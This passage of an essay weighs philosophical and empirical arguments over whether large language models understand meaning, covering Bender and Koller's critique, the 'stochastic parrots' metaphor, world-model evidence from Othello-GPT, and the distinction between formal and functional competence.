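Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the first premise. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for "prime number", since someone who can define primes, recognise them and prove things about them understands the term, although there is nothing to point at. It is less plausible for "red". Bender and Koller object that relations among representations leave out the intents that language is for conveying. They cite Stevan Harnad, who argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

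A second reply is that speakers inherit reference from their community. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. By the same reasoning, the octopus could use "coconut" to refer to coconuts without being able to pick one out. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They point out that the words in training text have a history of use that links them to things in the world.

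This is a good reply to the claim that a model's words are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model understands them. A photocopied sentence about elms is still about elms, even though the photocopier doesn't understand it.

Bender and Koller (2020) accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction, to the extent that these reflect what people intend. Many current chatbots have learned from images, human feedback and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller's argument therefore doesn't establish that these chatbots lack understanding, although people often cite it as if it did.

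Anders Søgaard shows how these disagreements combine in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025). He asks whether language models have meaning, or only chatbots trained on feedback do; whether that meaning is inferential (a matter of role in inference) or referential; and whether any reference depends on causes inside or outside the system. He finds defenders for five of the 16 possible combinations. He prefers a sixth, in which both language models and chatbots have both kinds of meaning, with internal and external causes. Two people who both say a model "has no semantics" may therefore be denying different things.

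Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that a system with beliefs and desires needs internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. They compare research on models' activations with several philosophical theories of representation. One requires an internal state to carry information about something, while another requires the relations among internal states to mirror relations in the world. They conclude that language models meet key conditions of each theory, but that the evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive. A model might represent a game board accurately without having stable aims.

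### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the argument about form much better known. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

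The passage helps explain why generated text seems coherent. People interpret words by imagining what the writer knows and wants, even when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues add that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. They say it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

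The claim that a network has a model of the world is separate from the claim that it has communicative intent. Researchers have to look for a world model in the network's activations because they can't tell from the training data whether it has one. Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences alone can produce a representation of a simple world. Communicative intent is harder to test because researchers don't agree on what would count as evidence of it.

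Bender and colleagues also cite results from a test of understanding arguments on which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had done well. Its score fell to chance when researchers added altered versions of the questions that removed misleading verbal cues. That was good evidence about BERT, but if such failures are evidence against understanding, success on equally careful tests must also count as evidence for it.

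### A description or a hypothesis

Bender has since explained the phrase in ways that make it harder to test. In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she says that calling a model a stochastic parrot is "just a description", meaning that it has no inner life. She considers the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, a better source for the metaphor than the image of the bird, which the 2021 paper drew on. "Stochastic" means that the repetition is randomised and therefore not word for word, so a model that produces new text is not a counterexample.

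Bender is right that new wording proves little, since even an n-gram table can produce it. But a model's ability to follow the rules of an invented language is harder to explain by how linguistic forms combined in its training data. She also says in the interview that when a likely next word produces a true statement, it does so "by chance". That can't mean luck in the ordinary sense, because GPT-4 almost always gave the right birthdays for very famous people.

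She doesn't deny that models that combine text and images may contain some mapping between the two, but she worries that people will overestimate it because they do so much of the interpretation themselves. This fits the 2020 definition, under which a model that connects "dog" to pictures of dogs has learned a small part of what people use the word to convey.

Bender held to her main point in 2026, telling El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*) that people imagine a mind behind the text, but that in this case there is none. Bender and Inie write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that even "the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. That claim is closer to Searle's position than to the octopus story, in which failing a test was supposed to reveal the lack of understanding.

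The 2021 paper's four authors do not all apply the phrase "stochastic parrots" in the same way. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, wrote in 2026 that complete AI systems, as distinct from the language models inside them, are not stochastic parrots. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the analogy "increasingly contested".

Critics can fairly object that the description doesn't help anyone predict what a model can do if neither new outputs nor perfect performance would count against it. This problem appeared as early as 2020, when Bender and Koller considered what would follow if models trained separately on text in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched translations. They admitted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

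Bender and Inie's partial answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who use words such as "understand" and "reasoning". They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

This is good advice, and the best experiments on activations follow it in substance. The edits to Othello-GPT, for example, would be just as convincing if the pattern for a disc had a meaningless label. But McDermott's warning also applies to "parrot" and "stitching", which suggest a mechanism without demonstrating one. Bender's description is defensible as a reminder not to assume a mind behind fluent text, but using it to argue that models can't reason assumes the conclusion.

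### Fluency and thought

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues draw a testable distinction between formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Choosing "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence. Working out where the keys will be after someone carries the table outside takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

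In people, language and thought depend on largely different parts of the brain. Some patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. How fluently something is expressed is therefore poor evidence of whether there is thought behind it.

Mahowald and colleagues found that language models had become very good at formal competence, while their functional competence was uneven and often depended on extra training or outside tools. Training with rewards and having models write out their reasoning have since greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming. This progress is relevant to their claim, which is about ability, but not to Bender's claim that there is no mind behind the text.

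Whether a model experiences anything is a separate question from whether it understands. Some people are born unable to feel pain, yet they can learn to use the word correctly, recognise injuries and advise others. They have a functional understanding of pain without having felt it. A model could likewise have a good functional understanding of many subjects and experience nothing. The probabilistic description can't settle whether a model has experiences, because the behaviour of humans, who do have them, also fits some probability distribution.

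### Agreeing on every result

Suppose the islander sends her catapult instructions to a current chatbot. It replies that she has tied the rope to the frame instead of the arm, so nothing will move. It then answers a hundred more questions about the catapult as well as an engineer would, including some about photographs of it.

Two observers accept all these results and expect the same performance on any future test. One says the chatbot understands catapults, because it can use a description to work out what will happen and what to change. The other says it doesn't, because it doesn't intend to tell the islander anything and can't take responsibility for its advice. Bender's view is much like the second observer's. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she answers the claim that people are stochastic parrots too by saying that people reuse phrases with "communicative intent" and because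 the phrases mean something to them.

Further tests of the chatbot's performance could not settle this disagreement, because both observers predict the same results. To settle it, they would have to agree on what "understands" means, and the catapult would work equally well under either definition if the islander followed the advice.
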